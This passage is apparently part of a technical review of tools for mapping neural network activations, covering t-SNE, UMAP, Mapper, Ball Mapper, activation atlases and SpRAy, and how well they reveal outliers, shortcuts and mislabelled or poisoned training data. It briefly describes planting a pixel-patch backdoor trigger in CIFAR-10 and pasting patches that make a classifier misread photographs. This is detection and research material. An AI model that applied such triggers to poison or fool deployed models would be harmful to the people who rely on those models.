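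Outliers are easier to see as a group if they all lie in the same direction. If they make up a share f of the data, they become visible at a distance of roughly 1/√f standard deviations. Frauds were 1% of the researchers' sample, so the threshold was roughly 10. Only 492 of the 284,807 records in the full collection were fraudulent, so the threshold there would be about 24. The sample may therefore have made PCA look more useful for finding frauds than it would be on the full data. Frauds that also differ along one of the main directions would be visible at smaller distances.

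Schubert and Gertz used PCA, multidimensional scaling, t-SNE and their own method to plot three standard datasets for testing outlier detection: colour measurements from pictures of small objects, the diabetes data and a set of thyroid data. The labelled outliers did not stand out clearly with any of the methods. In the thyroid data, columns with only two possible values also created artefacts on every plot. The labels may partly explain this result, since people can call a case abnormal even if its numbers are close to those of normal cases. Schubert and Gertz doubt that any method could find these outliers reliably without labels.

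An investigator can look at further principal directions or calculate each activation vector's distance from the plane of the plot. The distance calculation works even when the outlier's direction has too little variance to get its own axis.

### What an isolated dot justifies

An isolated dot or speck on a t-SNE or UMAP plot is a reason to look up the inputs behind it, check them for duplicates and see whether they are farther from their neighbours in activation space than is typical for other inputs. The dot by itself does not show that the network treats those inputs unusually. A lack of isolated dots is also not evidence that the layer has no outliers. Somebody searching for single strange inputs would do better to start with an outlier score computed from the activation vectors, then use the map to see what surrounds the highest-scoring inputs.

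In an activation atlas, an outlier can distort the icon of the cell it lands in, even if its position on the map looks ordinary. Suppose UMAP puts the vector (0, 100) in the same cell as 99 vectors of (1, 0). Their average is (0.99, 1), so the icon will look about as much like the one outlier as like the 99 ordinary patches. A strange icon in an otherwise ordinary region may therefore come from a single extreme vector, which an investigator can check by listing the lengths of the vectors in the cell.

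## How does a topological graph summarise activations without flattening them?

t-SNE and UMAP can hide a remote vector because they have to place every vector somewhere on the page. A topological graph shows clusters of vectors instead, so no single vector needs a position. This avoids the distortions of a flat layout, but the graph depends heavily on its settings, and the most common method, Mapper, usually discards isolated vectors before it draws anything.

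### Mapper on a noisy circle

To use Mapper, a researcher chooses a lens, a function that gives each point a single number. The software divides the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals. For each interval, it takes the points whose numbers fall inside and clusters them by their distances in the original space. Each cluster becomes a node. Because the intervals overlap, some points belong to two clusters, and an edge joins any two clusters that share a point.

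Rathore and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered around a circle. Their lens is each point's straight-line distance from the lowest point, and they cover the range of distances with three intervals that overlap by 30%. For a circle of radius 1, the distances run from 0 to 2, and the intervals are roughly 0 to 0.83, 0.58 to 1.42 and 1.17 to 2.

The points in the lowest interval form one cluster, an arc at the bottom of the circle. The middle interval contains two arcs, one on the left and one on the right. Their lens values are the same, but the arcs are at least 1.1 apart, so a clustering algorithm with a radius below 1.1 separates them. The highest interval contains one arc over the top. Points at distances between 0.58 and 0.83 belong to both the bottom arc and one of the side arcs, and these shared points connect the bottom node to the left and right nodes. In the same way,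 points between 1.17 and 1.42 connect the side nodes to the top one. The four nodes form a loop, like the circle.

The loop can disappear with another lens. If the lens is the distance from the centre of the circle, every point has a value close to 1 and each interval selects a thin ring. Given enough points, each ring forms one cluster, and the graph is three nodes in a row. *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) therefore describes Mapper as a summary relative to a chosen observable. TopoAct uses vector length as its lens, which is the distance from the origin of activation space, so activation vectors that formed a circle around the origin would appear as a chain.

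### What DBSCAN keeps and discards

TopoAct clusters the vectors in each interval using DBSCAN with the minimum number of points set to 5. A vector is a core point if at least five vectors, normally including itself, lie within the chosen radius. DBSCAN puts core points within that radius of one another in the same cluster, adds any other vectors within the radius of a core point, and discards the rest as noise.

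Suppose four photographs share a watermark and have identical activation vectors, far from all the others. DBSCAN discards all four because none is a core point, so they don't appear in the graph. A fifth photograph with the same vector would be enough to create a node.

Dividing the data into intervals makes DBSCAN more likely to discard small groups. If a remote group has eight vectors, four only in one interval and four only in the next, DBSCAN processes at most four of them at a time and discards them all. It could have kept them if it had been run on the whole layer at once.

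The remaining clusters may be long and thin, because DBSCAN can link vectors in a chain of short steps. Dłotko (2019) points out in *Ball mapper* that, with a similar clustering method, two points in the same Mapper node can be arbitrarily far apart. The average activation of such a node may not resemble the vectors at either end.

### TopoAct's graphs of InceptionV1

Rathore and colleagues made graphs of nine layers of InceptionV1, each from 300,000 activation vectors, 300 per class. They divided the range of vector lengths into 70 equal intervals, with overlaps of 20%, 30% or 50%. For DBSCAN, they tried a radius of 1,000 in every layer and a separate radius for each layer. They chose the separate radii by plotting the vectors' distances to their fifth-nearest neighbours in order of size and taking the value at the bend in the curve. These radii ranged from 260 in mixed5b to 1,750 in mixed4a.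 Combining the three overlaps with the two choices of radius gave six graphs per layer.

In TopoAct, a node's size shows how many vectors it contains, and its colour shows their average length. An edge's thickness shows the Jaccard index of the two clusters it connects, which is the number of vectors they share divided by the number in either. Clicking a node shows its three most common classes, up to five photographs from each, and synthetic images of the activations.

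Because the lens is vector length, edges join only clusters whose vectors have similar lengths. If the graph splits into two branches, vectors in one range of lengths form a single cluster, while slightly longer or shorter ones form two. If the branches meet again, they make a loop.

In the graph of mixed4c with 30% overlap and the layer's own radius, the split between animal legs and human faces starts at a node of 381 vectors. Its most common classes are "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". These seem unrelated by name, but the pictures of rugby players and elephants include both legs and faces, and the wigs are on people's heads. One branch contains legs, mostly from classes of dogs and horses. The other contains classes that aren't named after people but have people in their photographs, often with their faces in close-up. A group like this would interest an investigator looking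 for shortcuts, because its members share a feature that isn't in their labels.

Rathore and colleagues highlighted the same vectors on a t-SNE plot with a perplexity of 50 and a UMAP plot with 20 neighbours. The vectors were scattered across both plots, with no visible split. This disagreement doesn't show which picture is right, so they turned to PCA.

When Rathore and colleagues applied PCA to the branch vectors alone, the legs and faces lay along two distinct directions. The split also appeared when they applied PCA to all of the roughly 86,000 vectors inside the smallest box in activation space that contained the branches, so they concluded that it was not spurious.

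The PCA results show that leg and face patches occupy different parts of activation space. They are weaker evidence of a gap between the two, because DBSCAN selected the vectors in each cluster for being close together. Two pieces cut from opposite sides of a continuous cloud would also look separate. The box also isn't very local, since it holds more than a quarter of the layer's vectors.

Other graphs show similar splits. In mixed4c, one separates the dark round shapes of car wheels from the pattern of their treads, and in mixed5a another separates bird faces from mammal faces. A loop of six nodes in mixed4d seems to collect parts of dogs and foxes, including fur, ears, eyes and noses, but the synthetic image for one node is too mixed to identify.

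These branches and loops consist of fairly small clusters, but some other nodes in the graphs contain thousands of vectors. Most vectors have similar lengths, so intervals of equal width group too many of them together. Rathore and colleagues suggest adjusting the intervals so that each contains about the same number of vectors, but leave this for future work.

### ResNet and BERT

Rathore and colleagues also applied TopoAct to ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. In the last layer they examined, the graph splits at a node containing both horses and deer, and each branch contains only one of the two animals. None of the earlier layers shows such a clear split, so comparing the layers suggests where the network begins to separate the classes.

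A graph of the same layer also separates frogs from cats, which Rathore and colleagues say can have similar postures. They used 40 intervals with 20% overlap for the horses and deer, but 100 intervals with 40% overlap for the frogs and cats. The paper doesn't report whether either split appears with the other pair's settings.

Researchers ran 4,780 English sentences through BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons, and made graphs of the activations of all 81,857 tokens. In layer 3, a group of adjectives divides into words for size, such as "bigger", and words for quality, such as "better". In layer 9, prepositions divide by meaning, so "in" appears on one branch when it refers to time and on another when it refers to place.

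BERT's last layer contains an example close to an anomaly. "Me" and "my" start in the same nodes and then separate, but one "my" node includes a sentence with the phrase "riding on me bike", in which "me" is probably dialect for "my". BERT represented the word by its role, not its spelling. If an investigator had labelled the tokens by spelling, one label in this node would have looked wrong, although BERT's representation was reasonable.

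Vivek Srikumar, a language researcher who worked with the team, found some of these patterns surprising. His interest shows that researchers can use the graphs to form hypotheses, but no one independently tested how many of the groups would hold up.

### Ball Mapper

Ball Mapper, which Dłotko introduced in 2019, replaces the lens, the intervals and the clustering algorithm with a single radius. It draws a ball of that radius around one data point, then around another that no ball covers yet, and continues until the balls cover every point. Each ball becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their balls share at least one data point.

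The method discards no data, so an activation vector far from the others gets its own ball, which appears as a node without edges. *Topological Data Analysis Ball Mapper for Finance* (2022) gives an example in which most of the balls form one connected shape and two outliers stand apart. But the data are random draws from a normal distribution, where points are sparse far from the centre, so the two isolated nodes have no special cause.

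A Ball Mapper graph can depend on the order of the data. Suppose three points lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the radius is 1. If the software starts at 0, the first ball covers 0 and 1, and a second ball, centred on 2, covers 1 and 2. The graph then has two nodes, joined because both balls contain the point at 1. If the software starts at 1, one ball covers all three points and the graph has a single node. *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) recommends making both Mapper and Ball Mapper graphs with a range of settings and several orderings of the data.

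A good radius can be hard to find in high-dimensional spaces. For example, if 1,000 points form a bell-shaped cloud in 512 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, almost all pairs are between 28 and 36 apart. A radius below 28 gives nearly every point its own isolated node, while a radius above 36 lets a single ball cover nearly everything. Dłotko found a similar effect using 10,000 random points in 2 to 10 dimensions. In low dimensions, the average number of neighbours per node was roughly constant over a wide range of radii, but this range narrowed as dimensions were added. Activations usually vary mainly along far fewer than 512 directions, so the usable range for a real layer should be wider than in the bell-shaped cloud.

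### Are these graphs more faithful than a flat layout?

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) use Ball Mapper to map learned features and describe it as more faithful to the features' similarities than a projection. There are good reasons to agree. If the distance measure is Euclidean, any two vectors in the same ball are at most twice the radius apart, whereas t-SNE and UMAP guarantee no such limit for neighbouring dots. Two nodes are also connected only if they share a vector, so a lack of room on the page can't create a link between groups.

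The guarantee covers what is inside each ball, but not the overall shape of the graph. *Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper* (2026) treats the graph as a descriptive summary of which balls overlap and doesn't claim that the graph recovers the true shape of the data.

Mapper also reduces the vectors to a single dimension, the lens (here, vector length), but uses it only to divide them into intervals. Vectors that are close together always have similar lengths, which limits the damage. But if the overlap between two intervals is narrower than DBSCAN's radius, two vectors close enough for DBSCAN to link can fall in separate intervals. The graph may then show a break that isn't in the data.

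Node positions on the screen carry no information about distance in activation space. TopoAct uses a force-directed layout, which places the nodes to make the graph easy to read. Yan and colleagues let the user switch between a force-directed layout and one that places each node at the average UMAP position of its members. Switching moves the nodes without changing the graph. A separate node that appears far from the rest may lie only just beyond the radius in activation space.

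### How much do the settings matter?

*A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (Sen, Singh and Tiwari, 2026) tests Mapper algorithms on shapes with known structure. One is a Swiss roll (a sheet rolled into a spiral) with a hole cut in it. With height as the lens, a correct Mapper graph should have one loop, for the hole. The graph had one loop when the height range was divided into 6 or 12 intervals, but 26 loops with 24 intervals and 28 loops with 28. Narrow intervals contain few points, so a chance gap can split a cluster in two. If the neighbouring intervals bridge the gap, the graph gains a small loop.

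On 1,000 points around a noisy circle, Ball Mapper produced a graph with 63 loops when the balls had a radius of 0.1, one loop at 0.2 and 16 at 0.35. On 1,797 handwritten digits, each represented by 64 numbers, it produced a single connected graph with 11,054 loops, while ordinary Mapper split the digits into 12 separate pieces.

These counts make the graphs look worse than they are. Sen and colleagues counted loops as edges minus nodes plus separate pieces. Three balls that each overlap the other two give three edges, three nodes and one piece, so they count as a loop even if there is no hole between them. A full topological calculation would fill in that triangle if the three balls had a point in common. But someone looking at the graph sees the same triangles and has to guess which loops matter.

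The Swiss roll had only about 2,100 points, or 75 per interval with 28 intervals. TopoAct has over 4,000 vectors per interval on average, so most of its intervals should be less prone to chance gaps. But the intervals in the long tails of the vector-length distribution contain far fewer vectors, so unusually short or long vectors are more likely to form accidental pieces and branches.

Rerunning the method on new samples does not solve the problem. Sen and colleagues drew 50 random resamples of the Swiss roll and found that the standard deviation of the number of loops was 8.8% of the average for Ball Mapper and 14.9% for ordinary Mapper. Ball Mapper's count varied less, but it consistently showed hundreds of loops, which came from the way neighbouring balls overlapped on the sheet. Combining several Mapper graphs kept the Swiss roll in one piece, where a single graph had broken it into nine,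 but the combined graph showed about 27 loops instead of one.

In *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms*, Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues (2019) propose a mathematical way to find good settings for Mapper. To compare two clusterings, they match the clusters as well as possible and measure the share of points that still end up in different ones. They extend this comparison to whole Mapper graphs and calculate how much the graphs of different random samples disagree on average. Settings with less disagreement than nearby settings are good candidates. This lets an investigator choose settings by more than the look of the graph, but a stable graph can still be wrong, as the Swiss roll shows.

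Carrière, Michel and Oudot's *Statistical Analysis and Parameter Selection for Mapper* (2017) shows how Mapper's graph can converge, as the sample grows, to an ideal called a Reeb graph, which shrinks every connected set of points with the same lens value to a single point. The paper also provides confidence regions for features such as loops. Rathore and colleagues considered using these results but couldn't verify the assumptions behind them. Nobody knows whether activation vectors follow the required kind of distribution, or whether 300,000 of them are enough.

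TopoAct's makers therefore chose its settings by established rules of thumb. They acknowledge that users might adjust these settings until the graph shows what they want to see. *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), a tool that uses Mapper to compare explanations of a model's individual predictions, reduces this risk by automatically selecting settings based on how stable the graph is.

### Later uses

*HOLE* (2025) says that Mapper-based tools, such as TopoAct and its language-model counterpart TopoBERT, have dominated topological visualisation of neural networks. More recently, *TopoAlign* (2026) uses Mapper graphs to compare learned representations, and *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) treats each layer's transformation as a Mapper-like construction. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) applies Mapper to vectors that represent texts, to study ambiguous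 texts on which human annotators disagree. This use is the closest to a search for anomalies, since ambiguous texts and wrongly labelled ones can both appear among texts with a different label.

### How an anomaly would appear

Suppose an investigator makes a Mapper graph of all the training images labelled "speed limit", 60 of which are stop signs with a post-it note. If no ordinary speed limit sign lies within DBSCAN's radius of the doctored signs, the doctored signs form a separate piece of one or a few nodes. If a few intermediate images connect them to the rest at certain vector lengths, they may form a short branch. If DBSCAN links them to ordinary signs in every interval, they merge into the main cluster.

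On a graph of all classes, an anomaly could also appear as a node with an odd mixture of labels, such as rugby balls and wigs. TopoAct may not reveal the mixture, because it shows only a node's three most common classes. If ten images in a node of several thousand were mislabelled, their labels would probably not be among those three, so the investigator would need a full count of the labels.

Small pieces and short branches can also come from the settings. According to *MOUNTAINEER*, too many intervals or too little overlap can produce a loosely connected graph with very many nodes. An investigator who finds a separate piece can check whether it persists with fewer intervals and more overlap, and then measure its distance from the nearest vectors outside it.

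Copies of an ordinary photograph can form isolated specks on a UMAP plot, and this is one false alarm that the graphs avoid. DBSCAN links the copies to any other vector within its radius, so they stay in the surrounding cluster unless they are actually isolated. In Ball Mapper, a ball that covers the copies also covers the other vectors within its radius.

Rathore and colleagues hoped that TopoAct would provide a basis for detecting anomalies in data, but they didn't test it on planted anomalies in their paper. With the standard settings, DBSCAN also removes the smallest anomalies from the graph. An investigator can recover these by listing the vectors that don't belong to any node and looking at the corresponding inputs. The list may be long for a large layer, but sorting it by each vector's distance to its nearest neighbour would put the most isolated inputs first.

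## Can these maps reveal shortcuts a model has learned?

Researchers have used these maps to find shortcuts that nobody had planted or suspected, including watermarks, the padding around photographs and the heads of mannequins. In every case, a person had to look at a group on the map and recognise the cue. The most convincing studies then added or removed the cue to see whether the model's answer changed. But these searches have also missed shortcuts, even when the researchers knew what they were looking for.

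### Comparing two classes on an atlas

A dubious cue is easier to notice when the evidence for one class appears next to the evidence for a similar class. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues therefore plotted the activations for two classes together. An activation's horizontal position is the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and t-SNE sets its vertical position. An activation that adds 3 to the score for "scuba diver" and 1 to the score for "snorkel" lies 2 units towards the "scuba diver" side.

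The "snorkel" side showed clear tubes and bird-like creatures, while the "scuba diver" side showed shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, which also had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that InceptionV1 was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. To test this, they took a photograph labelled "snorkel", pasted in something that resembled the metallic icon, and watched how the scores changed.

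A comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark" revealed a detector that responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top prediction became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball". The first result is much more revealing because the picture contained no shark, whereas in the second it did contain a prominent baseball.

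The plot comparing "frying pan" and "wok" showed noodles on the wok side. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the "frying pan" score less than the earlier patches had lowered the original scores in their photographs. This fits the plot, where the noodle icons lay nearer the middle and so favoured "wok" only slightly. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

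Only the noodles are a shortcut in the strict sense. An air tank is good evidence of a scuba diver, and teeth are good evidence of a shark, but the detectors for them also respond to things that look similar. More training photographs of noodles in frying pans might remove the shortcut, but they wouldn't stop the network from confusing stitching with teeth.

### How well did the patches work?

Single examples can succeed by luck, so Carter and colleagues tested ten patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 photographs. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size. The second rate makes the patches look more effective because the network has several chances to misclassify each photograph. They also tested patches of random noise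 for comparison, since any patch might change the answer just by covering part of the whale or the frying pan.

Carter and colleagues tested only one model. They report that not every pair of classes yields a working patch, and that many icons have less effect or none. Adversarial patches, which an algorithm optimises to fool a network, work far more reliably. The researchers think a more systematic method would probably find more weaknesses than an atlas. The atlas provided the initial idea by revealing these patches before anyone knew to look for them.

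A person also has to choose which classes to compare. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 pairs, so nobody will look at them all.

### Mapping heatmaps with SpRAy

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) makes the search more systematic by grouping images according to which parts influenced the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed it to find what they call Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.

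SpRAy first makes a heatmap for every image of a class by passing the model's output score back through the layers to the pixels. At each neuron, it divides the neuron's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron holds 6 units and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2 units. SpRAy then shrinks all the heatmaps to the same size, which speeds up the rest of the analysis.

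Next, it builds a similarity graph, in which each heatmap is a node with links to similar heatmaps. One way to do this, as Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain, is to link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and calculate the strength of each link with a Gaussian curve, much as t-SNE does. From these strengths the software calculates a table called the graph Laplacian,

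L = I − D⁻¹S

where S contains the similarities, D contains each heatmap's total similarity to the others, and I is the identity matrix.

The eigenvalues of this table indicate how many clusters the graph has. A graph in two unconnected pieces has two eigenvalues of 0, and one in three pieces has three. If a few weak links join the pieces, the extra zeros become small positive numbers. Suppose heatmaps A and B have a similarity of 1, as do C and D. A and C have a similarity of only 0.1, as do B and D, and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.18, 1.82 and 2, and the large gap between the second and third suggests two clusters. If all four nonzero similarities were 1, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1, 1 and 2, with no gap between the second and third.

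Such a jump is called an eigengap. Each eigenvalue has an eigenvector, which contains one number for each heatmap. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues together give each heatmap a new set of coordinates, called its spectral embedding. An algorithm such as k-means can then use these coordinates to sort the heatmaps into clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used t-SNE only to display the result, so their evidence for a cluster didn't depend on how the plot looked.

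### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed a neural network and an older type of classifier, both highly accurate, using photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images in 20 classes. Individual heatmaps had already highlighted the source tag on the horse photographs, so they first checked whether SpRAy would find it too.

SpRAy sorted the older classifier's heatmaps for "horse" into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. One shortcut can therefore produce more than one cluster, here presumably because the tag's position depends on the photograph's format.

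Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a Ferrari and also cut it out of horse photographs. Removing the tag considerably lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" but hardly affected the network's.

The aeroplane class is better evidence that the map itself is useful, because the researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with how the network classified aeroplanes. SpRAy then found large eigengaps for that class, and one of the clusters consisted of heatmaps that highlighted the image borders. The network accepted only square images, so the software had padded the photographs to fit. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

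SpRAy groups a classifier's strategies without human interaction, as Lapuschkin and colleagues write, but a person still had to recognise that blue padding isn't part of an aeroplane.

### Would the activations have shown the same groups?

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested whether activations alone can reveal a shortcut. They added a 3×3-pixel grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane photographs in CIFAR-10 and trained a small network on the dataset. Then they scored each aeroplane photograph by how far its activation vector lay from the class average along the direction of greatest variance (the first principal component).

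They measured the result by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with the patch scores higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and theirs was barely above that. When they used the same patch as a backdoor, by adding it to photographs of other things and relabelling them as aeroplanes, the AUC was 1.0.

Their explanation is that a photograph with a shortcut also contains a real aeroplane, so its activations still resemble those of other aeroplanes. In the backdoor images, only the patch supports the label. This is a good reason to map attributions when looking for shortcuts, but the experiment is weak evidence that activations can't reveal them. It tested only one direction in activation space, and the network was only 49.1% accurate on clean images. A network that ignored the patch would also have produced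 an AUC near 0.5.

### Searching ImageNet

Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to ImageNet and the widely used classifier VGG16. Comparing the eigenvalues of 1,000 classes by hand was impractical, so they ranked the classes by a separability score. The score is high when the centres of a class's clusters are far apart relative to the spread within each cluster. They averaged the score over several clusterings of the same heatmaps, then inspected promising classes on UMAP plots of the spectral embedding.

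"Laptop" stood out in the ranking because of a large cluster of almost identical pictures. They showed the same computer-generated laptop from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid. Near-copies are often only a nuisance on a map, but the network may have learned to detect that particular outline from these.

In the "garbage truck" class, a cluster far from the rest contained pictures with the same watermark, which the heatmaps highlighted. The "carton" class had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. A less distinct cluster in the "stole" class contained mannequins, with much of the classifier's score assigned to their heads. The "mountain bike" class had a cluster of pictures with a grey border and a watermark.

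A suspicious cluster may not be the most separate one. Anders and colleagues divided the images in the "swimming trunks" class into 32 clusters and ranked the clusters by how much each contributed to the separability score. The top two contained ordinary examples of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks.

The upper bodies separated best when SpRAy used attributions to an intermediate layer, while the laptop lids and grey borders separated best with attributions to the input pixels. Anders and colleagues suggest that more complex cues stand out at deeper layers. An investigator who doesn't know what the cue is will therefore have to try several layers.

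To check the ranking, the researchers manually examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher score strongly indicated a suspected shortcut. In the other two sets, the score was essentially no better than chance at identifying the few suspected shortcuts, and some of the lowest-ranked classes had one. The researchers used their own judgment to decide what counted as a shortcut, which they acknowledge was subjective.

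### What happened when they removed the cues

Anders and colleagues tried two ways of making a network ignore a cue. The first adds the cue to training images of other classes, so that it no longer predicts a single label, and then trains the network further. The second, which needs no retraining, finds the direction in activation space that separates images with the cue from images without it, and moves every activation vector to the average position of the images without the cue along that direction. For example, if the direction corresponds to the first of two neurons, and that neuron's average activation without the cue is 0.5, the vector (5, 2) becomes (0.5, 2).

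Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of whether retraining has removed a shortcut, because a network that stops using the shortcut may score worse on test images that contain it. Anders and colleagues also pasted each cue onto every validation image from 100 classes. They compared networks retrained to ignore the cue with networks given the same amount of ordinary training.

Retraining clearly improved accuracy on the altered images for the Chinese watermark, and slightly improved it for the mannequin heads. The watermark on the garbage trucks had little effect on either network, even though it had formed one of the clearest islands on the UMAP plots. A separate cluster whose heatmaps highlight a watermark therefore does not by itself show that the watermark matters much to the model's answers.

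The largest effect was for "jigsaw puzzle", where the cue was the pattern of cuts between the pieces. Pasting this pattern onto every image made the ordinary network's accuracy fall sharply, while retraining brought it back to about 50%. Whether this was a shortcut is debatable, because the cuts are what make a picture a jigsaw puzzle, and a person might also say "jigsaw puzzle" when shown a dog with puzzle cuts across it.

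They tried the second method on a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. The dataset had a known flaw: colourful plasters appeared only next to benign moles, so a network that relied on the plasters could mistake a cancer for a harmless mole. Adding the direction for plasters to the activations of one layer reduced the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and the correction restored it to 0.96. This test is partly circular, because the correction removes the direction the researchers had just added. The heatmaps for unaltered photographs are more reassuring, because they show the network relying less on the plasters and more on the moles after the correction was applied at a deeper layer.

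### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on a much harder task. They trained networks on five image collections in which they knew both the correct cue and the misleading one. For each of four collections, they made two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the misleading cue matched the label in 980 images and contradicted it in 20. In the asymmetric version, the misleading cue's two values were equally common in one class, but one of them appeared in only 10 of the other class's 500 images. They used the fifth collection, 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, as it was.

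The networks learned the misleading cues well. In the simplest collection, Squares, the task was to tell whether a small square was dark or bright, and the misleading cue was the brightness of the background. The network trained on the symmetric version was 97.5% accurate on validation images with the same bias, but 51.1% accurate, about the same as guessing, on test images where every combination of square and background brightness was equally common.

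SpRAy's task was to sort the images by the misleading cue. The table shows the share of correctly labeled images in its groups, from worst to best.

| Collection and misleading cue | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Squares: background brightness | 81.8% to 100% | 98.4% to 100% |
| Smiling faces: opacity of a watermark | 20.0% to 99.4% | no usable labels |
| Blond hair: gender | no usable labels | no usable labels |
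| Breast cancer tissue: colour cast of the hospital's images | usable labels for one class only | 64.5% to 99.8% |
| Ovarian follicles: size (one version only) | 63.4% to 96.5% | |

Most of the high percentages come from the large groups. In the symmetric version of the smiling faces, SpRAy put 42 images into the two rare groups. According to the reported percentages, only 13 of them belonged there, and SpRAy missed another 7 that did. The result surprised Delzer and Bender because a watermark had been the standard example of SpRAy's success. They point out that their watermark appeared in every photograph and varied only in strength, while only some of the horse photographs had a tag. The rare groups were also tiny, whereas the tag was common among the horse photographs.

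Even these results required a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering of the spectral embedding almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots. Distortions in the plots could therefore affect the result. UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE, which gave smoother layouts, but it also tended to break the large group into pieces that could be mistaken for additional strategies. Delzer and Bender recommend looking at several plots of both kinds.

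The choice of layer mattered most, and Delzer and Bender found a good one only by trial and error. Heatmaps that were easy to read sometimes led to poor clusters, and ugly ones sometimes led to good clusters. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have obtained the same results.

SpRAy sometimes grouped images by features other than the known cue. It separated tissue images with a black bar across them, all of which were in the healthy class, and it grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender describe this as a distraction, which it was for their purpose of labelling a known cue. It could still be useful to somebody looking for unknown shortcuts, because the black bar predicted the label. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks relied on the bars or the backgrounds.

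Poor labels can also undermine the repair. One method penalises a network during further training for being sensitive to the misleading cue. On the follicles, it raised the average accuracy across the four combinations of label and cue from 72.5% to 79.8% when it used the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% when it used SpRAy's. The method's results also varied on Squares, where SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, so label errors are not the only explanation. Each rare group had only two validation images, so choosing the best settings depended partly on luck.

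The most consistently successful repair method uses no map. It creates slightly altered versions of each image that change the network's answer, then uses a teacher to check whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered images to the training set. On the asymmetric blond-hair collection, where SpRAy had produced nothing usable, this raised average accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2%. The teacher in these experiments was another network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, so the method had guidance that SpRAy did not.

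### How many shortcuts would such a search miss?

For ordinary datasets, nobody knows how reliably these maps reveal shortcuts, because there is no complete list of shortcuts to check the findings against. Tests with planted cues give a rough idea. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, and for each network a different digit appeared in a distinctive colour 20% of the time. Six of the ten received a high separability score. The network with coloured 8s did not, although it often mistook other digits in that colour for an 8. In the 2026 study, SpRAy's labels were good enough to use in a repair for only five of the nine versions of the collections, but labelling every image is harder than noticing that a shortcut exists.

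SpRAy detects shortcuts by finding unusual clusters of heatmaps, so it can miss a shortcut that appears in every image of a class. If every horse photograph had a source tag in the same place, all the heatmaps might highlight it and form a single cluster. SpRAy would then find no unusual group, even if the classifier relied only on the tag. Looking at a few individual heatmaps would be enough to reveal the tag.

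Cues without a location of their own are also hard to spot in a heatmap. A colour cast covers the same pixels as the tissue, and signs of gender overlap with the rest of the face, so a heatmap can look reasonable while the network uses the wrong information. Attributions to deeper layers can sometimes separate such cues, but they are harder to interpret than a bright spot over a watermark.

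## Can they find mislabelled or poisoned training data?

These maps can help find mislabelled and poisoned data if the affected examples lie apart from the correctly labelled examples of their class. A mislabelled image often lies near images that show the same thing under a different label. Poisoned images contain a planted trigger, and standard detection methods assume that these images form a separate cluster within their labelled class.

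### Building a Reeb network

In *Topological structure of complex predictions* (2022), Liu, Dey and Gleich look for wrong labels with a graph they call a Reeb network. It is related to the Mapper graph but uses each class's predicted probability as a separate lens, so a classifier with ten classes has ten lenses. Ordinary Mapper works poorly with that many lenses because dividing each one into ten intervals would give ten billion combinations, nearly all of them empty or with too few images to cluster.

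The software starts from a graph that links each image to its nearest neighbours. For photographs, Liu and colleagues took activation vectors from the last convolutional layer, reduced them to 128 dimensions with PCA and linked each image to the five with the highest cosine similarity.

Next, the software smooths the probabilities over this graph to avoid sharp jumps between neighbours. In each round, an image's new value for a class is half its original probability plus half the average of its neighbours' current values. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "gas pump" and its neighbours average 0.1, the image's value after one round is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. After five or ten rounds, the software rescales each lens to the range 0 to 1.

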